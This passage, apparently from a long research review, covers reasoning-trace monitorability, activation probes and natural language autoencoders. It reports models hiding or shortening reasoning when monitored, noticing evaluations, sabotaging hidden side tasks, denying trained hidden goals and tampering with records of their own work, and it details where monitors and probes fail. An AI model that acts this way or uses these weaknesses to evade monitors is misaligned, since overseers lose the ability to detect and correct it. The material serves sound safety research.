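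A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reached a similar but less certain result. It estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. It gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider one of 8 minutes to an hour. The uncertainty is large because Astra did so well on the longer tasks that the existing benchmark could no longer measure its ability properly.

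For a safety case like Schulz's, this increases the number of tasks for which a clean reasoning trace offers little reassurance. It is less clear how many of the added tasks are dangerous. A 40-minute mathematics problem is compact and needs no outside information, whereas breaking into a computer network involves trying things and reacting to the results. An agent doing that would leave a record of its actions even if it wrote no reasoning. Mathematics is therefore only a rough substitute for measuring how well models perform dangerous tasks without written reasoning.

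### Pretraining and architecture

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of why monitorability changes. It examined how each stage of a model's development affects two proxies for monitorability: the model's ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace and its control over the trace.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity:

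perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more reasoning without a trace.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for the same relationship. One plausible explanation is that published text often leaves out the author's working. To predict the last line of a proof that skips several steps, a model has to do something like those steps in its layers. Lower perplexity also tends to go with larger models and more computing power, though, so the correlation does not by itself identify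 the cause.

Whatever the cause, the finding is worrying for anyone who relies on traces. Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so ordinary progress would make traces less necessary.

A model's architecture, meaning the way its parts connect, also affects how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down. In a looped design, the activations go through the same layers several times before the model chooses a token. Press reports describe GPT-6 Astra as a looped model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, follows Google DeepMind in proposing a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can complete without passing through readable text. If the model that managed 50 steps in one pass went through its layers eight times for each token, it could complete 400 steps before writing anything. It would then need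 to write something down only twice before answering the 1,000-step task, instead of 19 times.

A model's depth sets an upper limit on how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, though it may not learn to use all of that capacity. The measure is useful because developers can calculate it from the model's design, before anyone has devised the right test.

### Training that changes the trace

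The later stages of training have mixed effects. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can increase the model's control over its reasoning trace. Training on text written by other models can also increase this control.

Reinforcement learning can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined training on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics. Monitorability sometimes improved even though the training did not reward it, but the gains depended on the training data and did not correspond to gains in ability. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since a model can learn to write more informative traces by default and also get better at changing them on request.

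Grading the traces themselves is riskier, as Baker and colleagues showed, and it can happen by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally let the traces of several models affect their rewards. After investigating, it concluded that substantial damage to monitorability was unlikely. A reviewer at Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. The amount of grading probably matters. Baker and colleagues applied the penalty deliberately and persistently, and a slight or occasional influence may not have the same effect.

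Developers may also be able to repair a damaged trace. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

*I*(trace; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | trace)

*H* is uncertainty in bits. If a model cheats on half of its tasks, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated on a given task. A trace that always settles the question provides one bit, and a trace that is equally likely whether or not the model cheated provides none.

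Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem. The reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

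The method rewards traces for predicting the output, the standard that Guan and colleagues defend, so it has the same limitation. A trace that only announced the answer in advance would predict the output well but reveal nothing about the reasons for it. This may be enough for catching harmful answers, but it would not be enough for finding out whether a hint or an applicant's name had influenced a decision. These tests also do not establish that the repair would survive further training of a leading model.

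### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appeared at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone do not explain it.

OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. These two factors correspond to the two stand-ins in OpenAI's November study. Astra still seems to have difficulty concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require, as the argument from necessity predicts.

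Much of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid being monitored. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model's ability to defeat a monitor when instructed does not show that it tends to do so. However, monitors are meant for cases where a model's tendencies turn out to be worse than the developer believed, and in those cases the model's ability to defeat the monitor is what matters.

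Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes better behaviour and worse monitorability as two ends of a seesaw. The two can also be hard to tell apart in the records, because both reduce the number of recorded incidents. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and its monitor catches 9, while a newer model misbehaves in 4 and its monitor catches 2. Recorded incidents fall from 9 to 2, but actual incidents fall only from 10 to 4, and undetected ones rise from 1 to 2.

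Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

UK AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release. In 96% of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its reasoning, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that this model is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

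Researchers know about this evaluation awareness largely because models mentioned it in their written reasoning. Such remarks led Schoen and colleagues to doubt their own figures for o3. If models stop making these remarks, testers will lose one of their best signs that a result reflects the test and not ordinary behaviour. A fall in their number could mean either that models recognise tests less often or that they no longer write about it.

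Reasoning traces still expose some serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to interfere with records of their own work, and their reasoning remained transparent when they did. Monitoring actions alone has also become less reliable. In UK AISI's simulated tests, recent models went undetected by an actions-only monitor more often than earlier ones did.

Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. A developer that relies on reasoning traces would therefore need to measure what each new model can do without them. A safety case that was sound for a model that could solve only six-minute problems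 without written reasoning may not hold for one that can solve forty-minute problems that way.

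## Experiments on models: detecting problems in internal activations with probes

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning still computes the answer in its layers, so evidence of a problem may be present in the activations even when it is missing from the text. Developers can look for that evidence with a probe. The probe's value depends on how many bad cases it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and on how many of those a monitor reading the text would have missed.

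### How to build a probe

Suppose a company wants a probe that detects when its coding agent special-cases tests. Its engineers would take these steps:

1. Collect a few thousand transcripts of the agent's work and label each one by inspecting the code, with 1 for special-casing and 0 for honest work.
2. Run the transcripts through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often one near the middle. Each token has its own list of numbers there, the activation vector *h*.
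3. Fit a weight for every number in the vector (together, the weights *w*) and a single constant, the bias *b*, so that special-cased transcripts score high and honest ones score low.
4. Combine the scores of a transcript's tokens into one score.
5. Use transcripts kept out of the fitting to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm.

The model itself doesn't change. For each token, the simplest kind of probe computes

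score = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The expression *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Take *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and *b* = −1.5:

*w* · *h* + *b* = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0

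The sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the probe would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The chance of special-casing in ordinary use may differ from 73% because it also depends on how often the agent special-cases. Even if 73% was accurate for training data in which half the transcripts contained special-casing, the chance would be only about 3% for an agent that special-cases one task in a hundred.

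Engineers usually fit the weights by logistic regression, which penalises the probe by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. A score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 if the correct label is 1 and 1.31 if it is 0. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average penalty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of probe designs, also tests a simpler method, which sets the weights to the average activation vector for deceptive examples minus the average for honest ones. If the deceptive average were (3, 1) and the honest average (1, 2), the weights would be (2, −1).

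*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations during its reasoning whether its answer would be harmful. Across seven models, reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.72. Averaging over all the tokens gave 0.91, and keeping the highest values gave 0.93. The probe's reading at a single token was unreliable because it moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

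### Why a probe costs so little

A probe uses activations the model already computes to produce its answer, so it adds only its own arithmetic. For a vector of 5,000 numbers, that is about 10,000 multiplications and additions per token. A text monitor is a second language model that has to process the whole conversation. A monitor with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is 800,000 times as many as the probe.

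This rough estimate is close to the ratio of about 760,000 that *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) calculated for a real probe and a text monitor of that size. With a ratio that large, a company can use a probe to check every token of every conversation. The probe loses this advantage if the company has to run the text through another model just to obtain activations. Outsiders who can use a model only through its developer's service usually can't read its activations.

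### Early deception probes and the choice of threshold

Much of the recent work builds on the deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in early 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from UK AISI, describes the method. Each training example paired a short factual statement with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement and fitted the probe to the activations at the last five remaining tokens. For a new answer, the probe's scores were averaged over the answer's tokens, and the threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

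These probes separated deceptive from honest responses on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of one average score per answer. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

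The correction changed only the threshold for raising an alarm. AUROC ignores that threshold, so it can make a probe look much more useful than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives a clearer example. Its probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the bad cases when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to flag 1%. For a company with 100,000 neutral turns a day, the stricter setting would reduce false alarms from 2,000 to 1,000 but lose two-thirds of the detections.

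### Long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These long prompts were mostly ordinary computer code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or in between. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

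This happens because harmful tokens have less weight in the average when the prompt is longer. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 before the sigmoid, and every other token scores −2. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (50 × 4 − 50 × 2) / 100 = 1, which is above zero and raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request leaves the average at almost exactly −2.

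Taking the highest token score instead would catch the request in a prompt of any length, but longer prompts are more likely to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored high enough to trigger the probe, about one in 1,000 harmless 100-token prompts would cause a false alarm, and so would almost every harmless 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages the scores over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, ten tokens of the harmful request still average 4, whereas one stray token among nine ordinary ones averages only −1.4. Their probe, called an attention probe, also learns which tokens within each run to weight most heavily.

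| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
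| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error also covers short prompts, conversations with several turns and other tests. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would annoy many users. The best design came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

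Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The redesigned probe achieved nearly the same overall error after training only on short prompts. However, it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

### Accuracy and timing against text monitors

A monitor that runs while a model is writing can stop a harmful answer before the user receives all of it. Guan, Chen and Pan compared four probes with two text monitors on answers from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. One text monitor was a language model they trained on the same examples as the probes, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety monitor. In the table, "first alarm" is the median position at which a monitor first flagged an answer, among the harmful answers it caught.

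| Monitor | AUROC on complete answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | First alarm | Safe answers flagged during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Text monitor trained for the task | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
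| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors beat every probe on complete answers. When monitoring answers as they were being written, Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful ones and did so earliest, while the rolling probe caught nearly as many with less than a third as many false alarms. The text monitor trained for the task did badly on unfinished answers, so access to the text is not enough by itself to detect harm in them.

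The probes' thresholds also carried over to new answers less well than Qwen3Guard's. When the researchers adjusted the averaging probe's threshold to flag 5% of safe answers in one set, it flagged 19% of the safe answers in the next, compared with 5.6% for Qwen3Guard.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found the opposite ranking when the task was to predict a harmful answer from the reasoning that came before it. General-purpose language models reading the trace reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the model that wrote it. Probes that were fitted to the model's own reasoning and kept the highest values reached 0.93 to 0.97. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples and the text monitors did not. The task itself should also help probes, because the text of a trace may give no hint of what the model is about to write, whereas harm in a finished answer is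 visible in the text.

In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and data, the trace looked safe but the answer was harmful. A company would most want a probe for these cases, because a monitor that reads the trace finds nothing wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probes caught roughly 40% of them.

### Sabotage by agents

The strongest results for probes so far come from tests on agents. In *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled for false statements. They then tested the probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some runs, told to carry out a hidden second task that the user had not asked for.

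After each action, software added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by a ready-made answer of "No". The probe scored the model's activations as it processed that answer. The software repeated this with "Yes" and used the difference between the two scores, which cancels out anything in the transcript that raises both. The model has to process the added text, so this method takes some extra computation compared with an ordinary probe.

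The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was much larger at a strict threshold with a false positive rate of 1%. There, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe on the largest Qwen model than for a text monitor.

Two features of the test limit what a company can conclude from it. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning traces, which often help a monitor a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the traces out because they expected traces to become less informative in future models. They also set every threshold using the test data, which a company could not do in advance.

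False alarms also add up over a long task. If each step had a 1% false positive rate and false alarms at different steps were independent, an honest agent would set off at least one alarm in 39% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99^50). On the set with longer tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down.

### New kinds of data

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not separate the examples it is later used on. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on another. The AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.88 for five of the seven models. It was 0.46 and 0.31 for the other two, worse than guessing, because those probes tended to score harmless cases above harmful ones. When the researchers used labelled examples from the second collection to train a classifier on how the probe's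 score changed during the reasoning, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 for all seven. The probe scores therefore contained useful information, but interpreting them correctly required labels from the new setting.

A single probe may be unable to detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions used to generate the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or the method of combining tokens. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. A company that knows which kind of deception it wants to detect can choose its training examples to match, but would remain exposed to kinds it had not thought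 of.

Cooney and colleagues found that probe accuracy dropped most sharply between models told to lie and models trained to lie. They trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One assumed the user was a woman and used feminine word endings when translating into French, but denied knowing anything about the user's gender. The probes were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 deception probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and a probe built around the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

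A language model reading the traces scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the trace revealed the hidden belief. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they usually ranked lies above honest answers. They therefore failed partly because their threshold, chosen on ordinary text, did not suit these models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the same types of hidden behaviour and added one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, and the median was 0.91. Their probes were trained on far more varied data than earlier probes and could combine information from several layers and many tokens. On the sabotage tests, performance was still improving as the training data grew to the full set, so earlier probes may have generalised poorly partly because they had so little data.

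Further training can also change the activations a probe relies on. Cundy and Gleave showed in 2025 that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector.

### Words in the text or a state of the model

A deception probe might respond to words about deception rather than to the model deceiving anyone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the 2025 probes partly did this. They flagged scenarios that merely concerned deception, and the deception in their test data was also visible in the transcript. Such a probe might be a substitute for a text monitor that uses less compute, but it would not provide the independent evidence that makes a model's internals worth reading.

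A direct test of a probe is to keep the words the same and change only whether they are true. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having one particular goal, so only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, a text monitor had no way to distinguish the lies from the honest denials, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

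The team also tested hints, as in the experiments on whether traces mention them. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to a different answer. On all but the smallest models, the probe nearly always detected from the activations whether the model had switched from its original answer.

This is good evidence that probes can detect more than the wording, but weaker evidence that a probe is needed to do so. The researchers also asked each model directly about the lie, without using a probe, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying it. Across the eight models with hidden behaviours, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probes did better on the sabotage tests, so they seem to add most where asking the model directly works less well.

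### Labels and beliefs

A probe is no more trustworthy than the labels it learned from, and labels for deception are hard to get because they depend on what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. An automated check disagreed with 34% of the labels in a widely used set of supposed lies.

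Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by targeting only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They trained the probe mostly on falsehoods that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. For example, if a file listing shows three files and the model reports four, anyone can label the report as false without making assumptions about the model's motives. They estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. However, the probe is not designed to detect true but misleading statements.

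Their results also show that a probe's success can depend heavily on the model's state at the time. They trained one model to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional cloud company. When the model denied this to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials, with a false positive rate of 2%. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe caught only 2%, so an auditor who tested only the free version would not have detected the goal. The researchers suggest that the model behaves as a different character with free users, one that in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

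Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple falsehoods might also detect strategic deception, but a company would have to show that they do before it took a costly step, such as pausing a model's use, based on a probe alone. A probe can still justify a closer look, because weaker evidence is enough for that.

### Honest mistakes

A lie detector also misses wrong answers that the model represents as true, and these account for much of the harm from over-trust. Other probes predict whether an answer is correct. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a math problem, whether the final answer would be right. The better of two probe designs had an AUROC of 0.82.

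A reviewer could use such a score to decide which answers to check first. At 0.82, though, many wrong answers would still score better than right ones, and a reviewer who trusted the score too much would accept them without checking.

### Moving a probe to another model

Companies replace their models often, and a probe fitted to one model usually does not work on another, because the two models may store the same information along different directions in their activations. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and the first model's activation for a text is (2, 0), which gives a score of 2. If the second model's activations are rotated by 90 degrees, its activation for the same text is (0, 2) and the score is 0.

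Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If a text's activation in the first model is (2, 0) and an anchor's is (1, 1), the angle between them is 45 degrees. In the rotated model, the activations become (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and the angle is still 45 degrees. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run on another's without new labels.

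They measure what survives the move as a share of the AUROC above 0.5:

share kept = (AUROC after the move − 0.5) / (AUROC on the same model − 0.5)

On one set of harmful conversations, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, so it kept 81% of its margin above the chance level of 0.5 (0.364 of 0.449). On another set it kept 90%. The average was at least 85% for each of the three types of task tested. A probe developed on a model with 1 billion parameters worked almost as well on a model with 70 billion as a probe trained on the larger model.

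A theorem by Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offers one reason why moving probes can work. Under standard conditions, if two models give identical scores to every possible next token on every input, their activations at the last layer must be related by

*h*₂ = *A* *h*₁ + *c*

where *A* is a reversible matrix and *c* a constant vector. Every linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other. Real models only roughly agree, and many probes read earlier layers, to which the theorem does not apply. Lee and Kondor do prove an approximate version, and they moved safety probes from a Qwen model to one from the French company Mistral without using any labels from the second model.

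Moving a probe to another model sometimes fails without warning. When Bakker and Louizos moved their mathematics probe to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.79, so the activations contained information that the moved probe failed to detect. Performance also fell more at a fixed false positive rate than one would expect from the AUROC. A company that moves a probe therefore still needs some labelled examples from the new model to check it, though probably fewer than it would need to train a new one.

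### Combining probes with text monitors

Since a probe is cheap to run and a large text monitor is often more accurate, a company can use the probe to choose which cases to send to the text monitor. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

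This arrangement saves money, but the text monitor never checks prompts that the probe confidently passes. Running both on every prompt and investigating anything either one flags could catch more bad cases, but it would mean paying for a full text monitor and dealing with more false alarms. The gain depends on whether the two miss the same cases. If each catches 80 of 100 bad cases, together they could catch anywhere from 80 to all 100.

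Parrack and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to judge a probe by its "black-to-white boost", which is how much a text monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 gives no boost if its scores add no information to what the monitor already has, while one with 0.80 could be valuable if it detects problems the monitor misses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* concludes from several such studies that access to internals helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript alone is enough to answer the question.

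A probe's warning is also useful only if it leads to action. Guan, Chen and Pan tested a model whose safety training had weakened after further training on harmless data. It complied with half of a set of harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards. When they substituted a refusal for every answer that a probe flagged, compliance fell to 4.2%, close to the level before the extra training. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The researchers obtained the activations by running each answer through a second, larger model, so this test lacked the usual savings in computation. Blocking answers flagged by text monitors also reduced the harm.

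## Experiments on models: translating internal activations into words

A probe can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or Korean to questions written in English. A company probably wouldn't have built a probe for that. To find the cause, researchers needed a way to describe an activation without first choosing what to look for.

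### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained an activation verbalizer without knowing what any activation meant. Their method uses three copies of one language model:

1. The **target model** stays fixed. It reads a text, and software records its activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way up the layers.
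2. The **verbalizer** receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The **reconstructor**, which has only the lower layers, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. It never sees the text or the activation itself.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

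Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and *ĥ* is (0.8, 0.6), the squared differences add up to 0.08, so the reward is −0.08. The verbalizer learns to write descriptions that lead to higher rewards, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from them more accurately.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, many snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses before starting the reward-based training.

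They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations give 0.2, the fraction explained is 0.6. The early training on guesses reached a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one of the Russian cases, a user had written in English about drinking vodka alone at three in the morning. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and found some when they searched the training data.

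### Why accurate rebuilding does not make a description true

The reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "a text about dogs" when the target model was processing text about bread. The reconstructor would learn that "dogs" stands for bread and rebuild the activation well, but the description would mislead a human reader every time.

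*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters told Claude to make its initial guesses false, then trained an autoencoder on them in the usual way. After training, 99.3% of the autoencoder's claims about the text were still wrong, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from honest guesses.

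Part of the explanation may be that Claude still quoted the last word of each snippet correctly when told to confabulate. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word explained 67% of the variance, so the rest of a description can be almost worthless without much effect on the score. Training did remove uninformative material. When the experimenters had Claude include a love of Carthage in every guess, the verbalizer soon stopped mentioning it.

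Even the version that started from honest guesses was mostly wrong, and its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reward-based training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better. According to the same post, it was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Yet it explained only 61% of the variance, less than the small model's autoencoder, so a company can't use the rebuilding score to judge how far to believe the descriptions.

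A verbalizer can also answer correctly without drawing the answer from the target model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier kinds of verbalizer on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better one answered 64% correctly from the activations of a Llama model. The same Llama model also scored 64% when given the text and the question instead of activations. On a second model, reading the text gave 68% and the verbalizer 61%. When the verbalizer had learned facts that the target model had not, it tended to answer from those facts, so a correct answer is poor evidence of what the target model represented.

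A company overseeing a model already has the text, so the valuable claims in a translation of the model's activations are the ones about something the model never wrote down, which are also the hardest to check.

### Checking a description

These tools typically err by producing fluent but false descriptions. Some errors are easy to catch, as when one description of the prompt for a rhyming couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim made the rebuilt activation worse than losing a false one did. This held only on average, so it is a weak test of any single claim.

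To check whether the verbalizer and reconstructor shared a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor still rebuilt the activations almost as well, so the verbalizer probably does not hide information in its exact wording. However, the test would not expose the code in the bread example, because translating "dogs" into French preserves its meaning.

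Editing a description is a more direct check. The model had planned to end its couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's rabbit words with mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, because the edited words didn't include the answer. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

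Unspoken evaluation awareness is harder to verify, since nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in the descriptions for 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model never mentioned a test in writing. To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, which generally lowered it, and pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested, which raised it.

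The percentages are a poor measure of how often the model was aware of being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if any one description mentioned a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of doing so by accident, about 5% of transcripts would count (1 − 0.999^50). The method can also miss awareness. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the researchers found signs of awareness in fewer transcripts using the descriptions than using the model's written reasoning, apparently because the sample rarely included the relevant passage.

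Reading every token would avoid this but would be impractical. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the tool to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means.

### Activation oracles

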